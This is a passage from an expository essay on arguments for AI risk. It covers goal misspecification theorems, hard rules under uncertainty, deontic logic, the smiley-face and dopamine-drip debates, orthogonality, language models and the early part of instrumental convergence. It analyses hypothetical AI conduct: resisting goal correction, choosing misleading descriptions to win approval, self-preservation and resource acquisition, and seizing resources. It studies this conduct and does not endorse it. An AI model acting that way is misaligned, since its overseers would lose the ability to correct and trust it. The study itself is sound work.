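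The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Human values are more connected than either version assumes. Someone who objects to robbery also objects to fraud and to hiring thugs, and an agent that learned the connection would need much less information. The theorem therefore explains well why lists of forbidden acts fail, but it is weaker evidence about agents that can generalise from such lists.

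Under the theorem's conditions, an agent that acts at random does little damage, because bringing about an extreme outcome takes skill. The paper also proves that, under a mild condition, some imperfect goal does better than no information if the designers limit how strongly the agent optimises it.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why an agent often affects the things its goal omits rather than leaving them alone.

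In the model, the state of the world is a list s of L attributes. People's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot's goal rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot changes the world gradually, moving only through feasible states, until its goal is as high as it can get.

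The first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the goal. This would increase the goal's value, so the state would not be final.

A small budget example shows how much harm this can do. Twelve units of money pay for three goods, in amounts x, y and z, and the true value of a split is ln x + ln y + ln z. The logarithms mean that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and that running out of any good is disastrous. The best split is 4 units of each, worth about 4.16. The designers forget the third good and tell the robot to maximise ln x + ln y. The initial split is 2, 2 and 8, and z cannot fall below 0.01.

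| x and y (each) | z | Robot's goal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

At first the robot raises the true value, because the third good had more than its share. Anyone who checked the results at the even split would conclude that the goal worked well. In the last step, the robot's score on its goal rises by only 0.17 while the true value falls by 4.43. The formal agent takes that step because it continues as long as any gain remains, however small.

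Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the goal because those are easier to measure. Total utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly, whichever two attributes the designers choose.

The second theorem states when the damage has no limit. Take any level of utility, however low. Whichever attributes the goal leaves out, maximising it will eventually push utility down to that level or below, if one of the missing attributes can fall far enough. In the budget example, letting z fall to 0.0001 brings the true value down to −5.63. The theorem requires the set of feasible states with at least a given utility to be *compact*. Loosely, this means that if the world changes far enough in any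 direction, the result is either impossible or worse than that level. (The budget fits the model exactly if each attribute is the logarithm of an amount.)

A reviewer's summary of the theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), on NeurIPS's review page, was roughly that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. This is fair, but it doesn't explain that the agent goes to the bad region because the most resources are available there for the things its goal includes.

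In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth raises two objections to the second theorem. First, the theorem shows only that a loss would occur if some missing attribute could fall far enough, and perhaps none can. If a law kept z from falling below 3, the robot in the budget example would stop at 4.5, 4.5 and 3, where the true value is 4.11, up from 3.47 at the start. Second, the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, but incomplete goals can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

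Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds if some missing attribute is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximising the goal will eventually leave people worse off than they are today. The budget meets the condition when z can fall to 0.01 but not when it must stay above 3. For real systems, the argument then depends on whether designers are likely to forget something that matters this much and has no other protection. Neth also stresses that these results concern the long run and do not show how quickly the harm arrives.

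Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every attribute missing from its goal unchanged, so that any gain on the goal is a real gain. But the robot would have to protect things that nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep replacing the goal, each time naming the attributes that matter most at that point. This works in the model if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. Neth objects that people use incomplete goals because they cannot measure everything, and this remedy requires them to measure any attribute when its turn comes. The robot must also let people change its goal, but under premise 5 it will resist this.

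### Wrong weights and stand-ins

A goal that includes everything people value can still cause harm if it trades one thing off against another at the wrong rate. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies goals that rise with every attribute people care about but may weigh the attributes differently than people do. If the attributes have upper and lower limits, then for any feasible state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, maximising some goal of this kind leads to exactly that state. This includes the state of this type that people like least. For example, a restaurant's AI agent might have a goal that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

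The damage done by a wrong weight depends on the form of the goal. In the budget example, if the designers remember the third good but give it a tenth of the proper weight, the robot maximises ln x + ln y + 0.1 ln z. It spends 0.57 on the third good, and the true value is 2.93, which is well below the maximum of 4.16 but far better than the −1.02 that results from leaving the good out. If the goal instead adds up the amounts themselves, as x + y + 0.99z, every unit moved from the third good to one of the others raises the total slightly. The robot therefore cuts z to its minimum again, and an error of one per cent does as much damage as leaving the good out.

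Cross and colleagues also ask whether testing could catch a bad goal. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible combinations of settings. It gives the right value to three of them and the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. The agent agrees with people about three quarters of the cases, but it will cause the collision because it values that outcome most. With a continuous range of outcomes, some catastrophic goal can pass any test that allows even a small rate of disagreement, because it can match human values almost everywhere and give a very high value only to a narrow range around the worst outcome.

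These results prove that such goals exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the goal with the spike as not particularly natural.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a proxy may correlate with the real aim in past data and still be a bad thing to maximise, because the correlation does not show what happens when an agent selects actions by the proxy. But some proxies never become harmful, and stronger optimisation does not always make results worse. The outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

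Replacing one proxy with another may only lead to a different failure. In a story retold in *Why Agent Foundations?*, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made, and it produced huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it produced nails like lumps of steel.

### Hard rules and uncertainty

A hard rule needs no weights, because no gain can outweigh it. But an agent is rarely certain what its actions will do, so a rule such as "never harm a person" must also specify how to treat risk.

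The strictest version of a rule against harm is "never risk harming a person", which permits an action only if the probability of harm is exactly zero. Moving a chess piece might knock over a clock and startle someone with a weak heart. Standing still might block a fire exit. A careful reasoner gives each of these harms a tiny but nonzero probability, so the rule forbids every action, including doing nothing. Muehlhauser and Helm note that a rule against harm can fail even without uncertainty, when every available action hurts someone.

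The designers might instead permit any action whose probability of harm is at most one in a thousand. Any limit they choose has odd consequences. A robot that takes 1,000 independent actions, each exactly at the limit, has a 63% chance of harming someone. Applying the limit to the robot's whole working life would keep the total risk to one in a thousand, but once the robot had used up this allowance, the rule would again forbid everything.

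A fixed limit, such as a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm, also ignores the size of the harm and of the gain. It forbids a two-in-a-thousand risk of bruising a child to pull the child out of a fire, yet permits a risk just under the limit of killing a thousand people to play one more chess game. The designers could correct this by weighing each harm against the gain, but the rule would then become a term in the utility function, and they would be choosing weights again. The limit may even give the robot a reason to avoid evidence. If its estimate of the risk is just under the limit, an inspection could raise the estimate above it and rule out the action.

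Uncertainty also affects goals that seem to have a natural end. In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses an AI whose goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips, such as one million. If the utility is 1 when there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise, the AI maximises the probability that the final count is right, which no evidence can raise to 1. The machine in the Riemann hypothesis example maximises its chance of a proof in the same way.

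Suppose the AI finishes the last paperclip, counts them all, and is 99.99% sure of the total. Counting again would make it 99.999% sure, so it does. It can then build better sensors, and then more computers to work out how the sensors might be wrong.

Penalizing the AI for its effort would make it stop. If each count lowers utility by 0.001, the second is not worth doing, because it raises the probability by only 0.00009. But the penalty has to cover everything the AI might use, or the AI will use whatever is not penalized. The designers could instead ask only for 99% confidence. The AI may then stop after the first count, but building the extra sensors and computers also meets the target, so the goal does not determine which it does.

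### Conflicting rules in logic

When two terms in a utility function conflict, an expected-utility agent adds them and takes the action with the highest total. A conflict can do much more damage in a logical agent.

Suppose a hospital robot has two rules. Giving a patient a drug is permitted if the doctor in charge has ordered it. Giving a patient a drug is not permitted if the patient's record shows an allergy to it. A doctor who hasn't seen the record orders penicillin for an allergic patient. The robot can now reason as follows:

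1. Giving the penicillin is permitted (by the first rule).
2. Either giving the penicillin is permitted or striking the patient is permitted (from step 1, because an "either-or" sentence is true if one part is true).
3. Giving the penicillin is not permitted (by the second rule).
4. Striking the patient is permitted (from steps 2 and 3).

Every step is valid in classical logic, although neither rule mentions striking anyone. The same steps would prove that any other action is permitted, and also that it is forbidden. Logicians call this *explosion*. A robot that does whatever it can prove is permitted could then do anything.

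Rules for robots often use *deontic logic*, which *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* describes as a logic for reasoning about ideal and actual behaviour. It adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. In the standard system, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, so an ordinary moral dilemma, in which two duties clash, is a contradiction and causes an explosion, meaning that any statement can be derived from it.

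Other logics prevent this. *Paraconsistent* logics reject one of the steps, often the last, which infers B from "A or B" and "not A". That inference can fail if A can be both true and false. The contradiction about penicillin then no longer affects other actions, but the robot still can't tell whether to give the penicillin. *Defeasible* logics let one rule override another, so the allergy rule could override the doctor's order. That gives the robot an answer if the designers have ranked the two rules, but a wrong ranking would be another mistaken constraint.

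In 2006, the logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed that robots in sensitive jobs should follow an ethical code written in deontic logic. Such a robot takes an action only if it can prove from the code that the action is permitted. It also performs the actions the code requires, and it can explain its proofs in ordinary English.

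The designers can use the same logic to check a code before a robot follows it. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) works through an example with two hospital robots, four ethical codes and formulas that rate the results of the robots' actions. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) reports that in an example with several agents, the automatic theorem prover Hyper proved that a particular code, if in force, guarantees a desired outcome.

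The chess robot may do anything that its specification does not discourage. Bringsjord's robot must prove that an action is permitted before taking it, so it stays still when its code does not cover the action. This is usually safer, although a hospital robot that does nothing can also let a patient die.

The protection depends on the code being consistent, since in classical logic a contradiction would let the robot prove that everything is permitted. The designers would have to check the rules against every combination of facts the robot might meet, because rules that are consistent on their own can conflict in a particular case. The two rules about drugs, for example, conflict when a doctor orders penicillin for an allergic patient. Even if the code is consistent, a proof that a constraint holds shows only what follows from the code. If the code wrongly classes a harmful treatment as permitted,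 the robot can prove that the treatment is permitted and then give it.

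## Whether an intelligent machine would obey an instruction it knows to be wrong

Under premise 3, the agent follows its specification as written, even if it knows that its designers meant something else. A common reaction to the story of the Riemann hypothesis machine is that anything clever enough to take over a planet would notice that nobody had wanted this. The machine could notice this and would still follow its specification.

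### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm present the premise as a fable. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you will have to give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone mentions. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told, even polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

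The genie has two dangerous properties. *Superpower* means it can reshape the world, so it reaches its goals by efficient methods nobody expected. *Literalness* means it recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, and has no common sense to soften them. If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If you tell it to satisfy human desires, which are inconsistent and conflict from person to person, it would find it easier to rewire everybody to want only to lie on the ground.

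Literalness could mean that the machine can't work out what people meant, or that it can but its decisions don't depend on what they meant. A machine that misunderstands ordinary requests is less frightening, since it would probably also misjudge the people it had to outwit. The risk argument depends on a machine that understands what people meant and carries on regardless. Muehlhauser and Helm's definition of literalness fits either reading, but their account of intelligence fits the second, more dangerous one. They replace "superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", meaning a machine that is very good at achieving whatever goals it has in many environments. That definition doesn't imply that the machine will be honest, feel that it has made enough paperclips, or respond to moral argument.

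### The smiling faces

The longest-running dispute over premise 3 began with *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that machines should learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and that designers should then hard-wire them to value what they had learned to recognise as happiness. In a book chapter he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it did, a superintelligence with that network as its goal might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

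In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky contradicted himself by assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, quotes Hibbard as holding that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognizes human expressions more accurately than people do.

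In a June email, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way someone wants. Any computer can tell a smile from a smiley, because the two images contain different pixels. But the pixels do not show which images people would count as good examples of happiness.

Yudkowsky gave an example in which the training data contain three human smiles, marked "plus", and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked "minus". The machine then meets eighteen new items, including two human smiles and three smileys. The rule "human smiles" picks out two of the new items, while the rule "anything with the shape of a smile" picks out five. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and nothing in the new items shows which one the designers had in mind. Yudkowsky compared this to a well-known story about an army network that was supposed to detect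 tanks in photographs but learned to detect cloudy days. A much larger network trained on the same photographs would have failed in the same way.

Three days later, Hibbard (2006) replied by email that people constantly rely on agreed classifications to understand each other. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn these classifications too, as long as it was rewarded for agreeing with people, and that people very clearly agree that a molecular smiley is not a human being. By then Hibbard had dropped the hard-wired recognition in favour of a 2004 design in which people's agreement trained the machine's definition of happiness, and happiness under that definition trained its behaviour. Yudkowsky thought this moved the problem without solving it, because the machine might now build tiny speakers that play "Yes! Good job!"

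Hibbard was right that a capable learner with varied enough examples can acquire a human concept. But he also required that the machine be rewarded for agreeing with people, so the result depends on the reward as well as on intelligence. His two "contradictory" assumptions can also both be true of one machine if they describe different parts of it. In the 2001 design, the smile recogniser stays as the designers installed it while the rest of the machine keeps learning. The machine could learn everything about human happiness and still take its goal from the old recogniser. Hibbard acknowledged an error in the proposal in a September 2012 note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*.

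### Loosemore's contradiction

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) turned Hibbard's complaint into a general argument. The nanny is an AI told to maximise human pleasure, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore thinks such a machine looks possible only to people who take canonical logical AI for granted.

A machine of this type represents things in the world with basic symbols called knowledge atoms. Logical machinery joins the atoms into propositions, each with some degree of truth, and applies functions that preserve truth. The atoms contain no active machinery that could make their combinations unpredictable, and it is fairly clear what each one stands for. A goal manager stores goals as propositions, breaks them into subgoals, and chooses whatever maximises expected utility.

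Loosemore claims that writers on AI risk make an unstated assumption, the *Doctrine of Logical Infallibility*. Under the doctrine, once the machine has reached a conclusion, no evidence can make it doubt the reasoning behind it. The conclusion can still be uncertain, such as an 80% chance of rain, but the machine would never consider that the process that produced the 80% might have gone wrong.

An intelligent machine, however, would know five facts about itself:

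- Many of its abstract symbols have no clear reference. It may have a symbol for infelicity and be unable to point with confidence to an instance of it.
- New information can overturn what it now takes to be true.
- The probabilities it reasons with contain unavoidable errors.
- The techniques behind its reasoning engine may be under constant review, and an update can have unexpected effects on its conclusions, especially after long or abstract chains of reasoning.
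- It has limited resources, so it must cut its searches short, and a conclusion may depend on exactly where it stopped.

The machine therefore knows that its reasoning is fallible but acts as if it were infallible. Loosemore thinks no coherent intelligence, let alone an unstoppable one, could tolerate such a blatant contradiction. He imagines the programmers telling the nanny that the drip is a clear example of the errors it knows it can make, and the scenario works only if the nanny replies that it doesn't care.

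Loosemore's alternative is *swarm relaxation*. The elements of such a system may have no clear meaning individually. They keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, and no single constraint is decisive. Suppose the nanny worked this way, and its pleasure readings supported the drip with a weight of 5. Perhaps 200 weak constraints, each with a weight of 0.1, would count against it, such as that people are shouting "no", that doctors normally ask for consent, and that the happy characters in novels do not live in bottles. Together these weigh 20, so the system settles on another plan. According to Loosemore, people are swarm relaxation systems, about seven billion of them, while no working canonical logical AI has human ability.

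He ends by predicting that a canonical logical AI, if somebody built one, would discover the contradiction in its own design and change itself into a swarm relaxation system. It would also protect the code that checks its plans against its programmers' intentions as well as it could.

### Doubting a belief and doubting a goal

Loosemore later posted a longer version of the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where many defenders of the risk argument write. The main reply came from a commenter called Furcas, who agreed that the doctrine is crazy but denied that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believed it. In their scenarios, the nanny listens to the protests, updates its beliefs, and understands that its programmers regard its goal as a mistake. Its actions don't change, because its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its programmers want.

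Suppose the nanny maximizes expected utility, and its utility is the average reading on a pleasure meter that runs from 0 to 100. It expects 60 from ordinary life and 95 from the drip. At first it thinks there is a 0.5 probability that its programmers would reject the drip. After they protest, it raises that probability to 0.999. The drip still has an expected utility of 95, because the meter readings don't depend on what the programmers meant.

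Suppose a doctor shows the nanny that the drip has a 50% chance of stopping the patient's heart, which would give a reading of 0. The expected utility of the drip falls to 0.5 × 95 = 47.5, and the nanny drops the plan. It has admitted and corrected a mistake. All five of Loosemore's facts can be true of this machine, and it can account for them all when it estimates the effects of its actions. It can also accept without contradiction that it may be wrong and still act on its best estimate, as doctors and pilots do every day.

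An error is always an error by some standard. The nanny judges the drip by the goal it has, and by that standard the drip is a success. The programmers made a mistake by their own standard when they wrote the goal. The nanny can know this without sharing their standard, just as a historian can know what a medieval king wanted without wanting it too.

Yudkowsky and others make the same point with evolution. Natural selection gave people sexual desire because it led to children, but people who learn this do not conclude that contraception is a malfunction. The comparison is imperfect because programmers, unlike natural selection, have intentions and can object. But it shows that an intelligent agent can understand the process that shaped its desires and feel no pressure to serve it.

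The reply is weaker if the goal itself leaves something for the machine to find out. The first of the five facts matters here. Suppose the programmers told the nanny to maximise whatever people mean by "happiness", instead of defining happiness by a meter. The protest is then evidence about what the goal means. If the nanny is 99.9% sure that the word excludes life on a drip, and such a life is worth 0 on that reading, the expected utility of the drip is about 0.001 × 95, or roughly 0.1, which is far below that of ordinary life.

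Much of the disagreement on LessWrong came from this difference. Loosemore's critics thought of a goal as a complete measuring procedure, while Loosemore and some others thought of it as a short description whose details the machine would fill in from everything it knew. Designs of the second kind are possible, and agents built to be uncertain of their goal are a leading proposal for making AI safe. But even a goal of this kind has a fixed part, the rule for what counts as evidence of its meaning. If the rule says that "happiness" means whatever people call happiness when asked, the nanny has an incentive to influence their answers and will not treat doing so as cheating.

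### Loosemore's answers

Loosemore answered Furcas that he had talked to Omohundro at the workshop where he presented the paper, and that Omohundro accepted "without hesitation" that the doctrine was implicit in all the types of AI that he and the others were discussing. This is only Loosemore's side of the conversation, and it is hard to know how much Omohundro was conceding, because Loosemore used the doctrine's name for two different things. In the paper, it describes a machine that cannot suspect its own reasoning. In the discussion, he said it was shorthand for a machine that knows its programming is faulty and is hard-wired to go ahead anyway. Omohundro could accept that a utility maximiser fits the second description without accepting that it fits the first.

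To illustrate the second meaning, Loosemore described a gardening machine whose goal is to pick strawberries. Its planner concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. Everything else the machine knows implies that the kitchen will receive smears of charcoal, and the people in the kitchen are protesting. Loosemore finds it ludicrous to call the machine superintelligent if it uses the flamethrower anyway.

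He is right about the gardener, but the nanny's case is different. The flamethrower would produce charcoal instead of strawberries, so it fails by the gardener's own goal, and any competent maximiser would reject it. The drip does exactly what the nanny's goal rewards. The cases would be parallel if the gardener's goal were something like "remove all strawberries from their stalks", since the flamethrower would then be a reasonable tool.

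Other commenters accused Loosemore of winning the argument by defining superintelligence to exclude any machine that would use the drip. Loosemore replied that the charge fails if there are substantive grounds for distinguishing two kinds of system. There are such grounds, since a machine that judges every plan against all the context it has works differently from one that exempts its goal from that judgement. But this difference doesn't prove that the second kind of machine must be incompetent.

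His best argument for that conclusion is about the machine's development. In the discussion he granted that certain planning mechanisms would produce the behaviour his opponents describe, but he thought that such a machine would make similar blunders throughout its development and so never learn enough to outwit anybody. This argument succeeds against the example of the gardener with the flamethrower. But the nanny makes no blunders by its own standard, and while it is weak it may look excellent, because its best way to raise the meter is to tell jokes and bring people soup. Yudkowsky's smile machine likewise appears to work during development and fails only when it becomes able to make smiles without people.

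Still, the argument has some force, because a badly written goal will often cause small problems early on. A nanny AI might sedate a crying baby, which would give its programmers a chance to correct the goal. This makes premise 2 less likely to be true when the mistake is crude, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to correct itself.

The same distinction counts against the prediction that the machine would redesign itself to be safe. A self-improving nanny has good reason to use more context in its predictions, and may well adopt something like swarm relaxation to do so. It has no reason to let that context change its goal, because a successor that cared about consent would produce lower meter readings. (Premise 5 covers whether agents do protect their goals this way.) The redesign would make people safer only if the nanny already valued its programmers' approval.

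A swarm relaxation system can have the same problem despite its many constraints. Standard networks of this type, in which the links between elements work equally in both directions, settle by raising a single score for how well the constraints fit together. That score can leave something out, like any other goal. Loosemore's design has an advantage over a goal written in one line, because it is less likely to leave out everything that matters and no single mistake decides the outcome. But this does not guarantee safety, since the seven billion existing examples, humans, include murderers and dictators.

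### "Do what I mean"

If the machine can understand its programmers' intentions, they might tell it to follow those intentions. Programmers have long joked about a command that would do this, called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". In a 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes at length, Yudkowsky argued that people who expect a machine to correct its own instructions are imagining a ghost inside it, an agent that exists before its code, reads the code, and decides whether to obey. There is no such agent, because whatever reviews the code is more code, which programmers can also get wrong.

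Loosemore objected that checking a machine's plans does not require a ghost in the machine, because one part of the program could compare the plans with what the programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but he warned that if the check takes the form "maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code", the machine might score highest by rewiring the programmers' brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking them first. He accused Yudkowsky of quietly assuming that efficiency overrides every other instruction.

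Yudkowsky and Loosemore are each right about a different design. Yudkowsky's check is a term in the machine's goal, and a term that rewards satisfied programmers rewards any method of satisfying them, including rewiring them. Loosemore's check is a hard rule, "take no action until the programmers have approved it". Rewiring a programmer is an action, so the rule forbids it without approval, however efficient it would be.

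The hard rule is vulnerable because it relies on the words "action" and "approved". The machine must be allowed to ask questions without approval, or it could never ask for approval. It can then choose how to describe a plan, which details to mention, and when to ask. Suppose there are ten truthful descriptions of the drip plan, and the programmers would approve only the one that makes it sound like a routine medical trial. If the goal favours the drip, the machine picks that description. The designers can add a rule against misleading people, but they then have to define "misleading".

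Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a similar failure. An imaginary device called the Outcome Pump grants wishes by making specified outcomes more probable. It has an Emergency Regret Button, and it treats any future in which the user presses the button as extremely bad. The designers meant this to prevent regret, but it only prevents the user from pressing the button. When the user reaches for the button, a burning beam kills them before they can press it.

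Timing is also a problem for a machine that improves itself from modest beginnings. The programmers must write its goal at the start, before it can understand an instruction like "do what we mean" and before there is a superintelligence to ask how the goal should be written. By the time the machine understands the instruction, it is already acting on whatever goal they managed to write instead.

### Whether a wise machine would discover what is right

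A more ambitious objection relies on *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, rather than on the programmers' intentions. If moral realism is correct, a superintelligence should be better than people at finding out which moral claims are true, and it would stop the drip once it discovered that the drip is wrong.

The last step also assumes *moral internalism*, the view that sincerely judging an act to be wrong necessarily gives one some motivation not to do it. If this view is false, the nanny could list every moral truth correctly and have no motivation to act on any of them. Yudkowsky included "moral internalism is false" in a short list of claims he put to the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic about AI risk. Caplan (2016) replied that he agreed AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the "moral internalism" wording too full of jargon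 to judge.

The standard answer to the objection is the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom stated in 2012. It says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down cannot function. He therefore claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal of manageable complexity that doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

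Armstrong argues by working out what would follow if there were a goal G that no highly capable system in the real world could have. A human society that spent a million years trying to design a capable system with that goal, with huge resources and a full understanding of AI, would have to fail. So would any process of evolution or reinforcement learning. A rich and determined society that adopted G as its own aim would also fail to achieve it, because the society would itself be a capable system pursuing G. Armstrong thinks this last consequence contradicts everything we know about human nature. For example, a paperclip company with enough money could presumably make a great many paperclips if a billionaire offered it a big enough bribe.

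Armstrong notes that if an expected-utility agent has an explicit utility function, its designers can replace that function and the agent's methods of learning and planning will work as before, so this case needs no elaborate argument. He gives the longer arguments for systems such as neural networks and human beings, whose goals are not stored in a separate place.

Some philosophers and AI researchers expect morality to bind every agent. The AI researcher András Kornai builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must claim a right to freedom and well-being, because it needs both to act. On this argument, an agent that claims the right just because it is an agent would contradict itself if it denied the right to other agents. Mark Waser, another AI researcher, proposes that certain moralities are attractors, towards which any AI would drift if it began with a few mild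 constraints.

Under Gewirth's argument, as under Loosemore's, the dangerous machine would contradict itself, and the argument has a similar gap. The chess robot needs freedom to win games, and can calculate that it would win 500 fewer games if it lost its freedom, but nothing forces it to claim a *right* to freedom. Without that claim, it does not contradict itself when it locks up an opponent. Waser's proposal is harder to rule out, but it depends on the mild constraints, which somebody would have to put in correctly.

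According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligent machines with terrible goals are possible. People sometimes infer more from the thesis, but it doesn't cover how often anyone would build such a machine. Armstrong points out that real designers will aim for a small subset of the possible goals, and he treats the thesis mainly as a warning that a machine won't have those goals just because it is intelligent.

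### What language models change

Large language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and they plainly understand most of what people mean. A current model asked to make a family happy would not need to be told that a dopamine drip is out of the question. The version of premise 3 in which the machine cannot understand the intended meaning therefore matters little now. Language models also ease the problem of timing, because they acquire a good understanding of human values before developers train them to act as agents, and developers can use that understanding in training. In Anthropic's "constitutional" method of 2022, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and further training reinforces the revised behaviour.

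In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argues that people should change their view of how hard alignment is because OpenAI's GPT-4 openly tells users which outcomes are good or bad, about as well as an average person. His claim concerns what designers can get out of a system, since one that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. Earlier writers had presented the complexity of human values as a major obstacle to building a system that gives such judgments, and Barnett thinks that models have largely removed it. He does not accuse those writers of believing that AI would fail to understand human values.

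Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads AI risk research with him, deny that this was the main obstacle. They say the hard part was always making the machine *care* about the values it understands. Barnett's judge might also have the flaw Cross and colleagues described, and rate some catastrophe highest even though it agrees with people on almost everything else.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of short posts, Barnett answers that the models already do more than understand. They carry out their users' instructions as intended and refuse some harmful ones. He grants that GPT-4 might be lying about its motives, or might predict human morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible that the good behaviour taught in training generalises naturally, as one would expect with a person. He adds that this does not show smarter-than-human systems will be easy to align.

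The two sides have kept these positions as models have improved. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made with modern methods would kill everyone, because training does not let developers choose the resulting system's goals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful in a January 2026 essay. He treated dangerous AI behaviour as a real risk, but rejected the assumption that a model must pursue one narrow goal, and said that the models his company studies are psychologically much more complicated than that.

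This disagreement rests on two views of how a trained model chooses its actions. Suppose a company trains a model to write software. On the first view, the model searches for the actions most likely to get the software written, and it will consider seizing a data centre if that helps. It treats the company's likely objection only as an obstacle. On the second view, training has directly shaped the model's habits of thought. The model writes code, runs tests and asks questions because training reinforced those actions, and it never searches through every possible route to the finished program. Acting on its understanding of what the company wants can then be one of those habits.

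For a formal agent, Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, since the agent gives weight to its designers' intentions only if its decision rule includes them. For a trained model, whether the premise holds depends on what training has produced, and the answer may differ from one model to the next. A trained model could become more like a formal agent if developers rewarded it for results on long tasks without checking how it got them.

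## The basic drives and how each is derived

Under premise 4, almost any final goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources. The informal argument for the premise requires little more than the expected-utility formula and some assumptions about the machine's goals and abilities.

### The lists

Omohundro revised his list of drives several times. His 2007 paper lists four, and the abstract of his 2012 chapter, on his website Self-Aware Systems, lists six. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its current name, instrumental convergence, and listed five.

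| What the agent does | Omohundro 2007 | Omohundro 2008 | Omohundro 2012 | Bostrom 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in operation | self-preservation | self-protection | self-protection | self-preservation |
| Keeps its goal | part of self-preservation | protecting the utility function | goal preservation | goal-content integrity |
| Gets more resources | acquisition | acquisition | acquisition | acquisition |
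| Uses resources better | efficiency | efficient use | efficiency | technological perfection |
| Improves its own thinking | taken for granted | self-improvement, rationality | self-improvement | cognitive enhancement |
| Copies itself | – | – | replication | – |
| Finds new ways to gain utility | creativity | – | – | – |

Self-improvement was described in 2007 as the process that produces the drives, but by 2008 it was listed as one of them. Creativity is missing from the later lists, although the 2012 chapter still mentions it before concentrating on the other drives because they cause bigger problems. Goal preservation belongs to premise 5.

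### What the drives have in common

Everything an agent does uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Omohundro describes a rational agent as a device for converting these four resources into expected utility.

Let V(R) be the highest expected utility that an agent can reach with resources R. An agent with more resources can still carry out every plan it could before, because it can leave the extra unused. V therefore never falls as R grows, and for almost any goal the agent can use some of the extra, so V rises. This gives the agent four ways to do better: lose fewer resources, get more of them, use them more efficiently, or find new things to do with them.

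The argument assumes that holding unused resources does an agent no harm, which isn't always true. For example, a robot with gold in its cupboard may attract burglars. Even if more resources would help, the agent has to compare the gain with the effort of getting them, so each drive depends on further conditions.

An agent has a drive to do something, in this sense, if not doing it would lower the agent's expected utility. The agent can ignore the drive if its goal gives it a reason to, but it still loses some expected utility. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner pull that willpower might resist. He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to file their tax returns, although filing them prevents trouble that would interfere with most other things people want.

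### Self-protection

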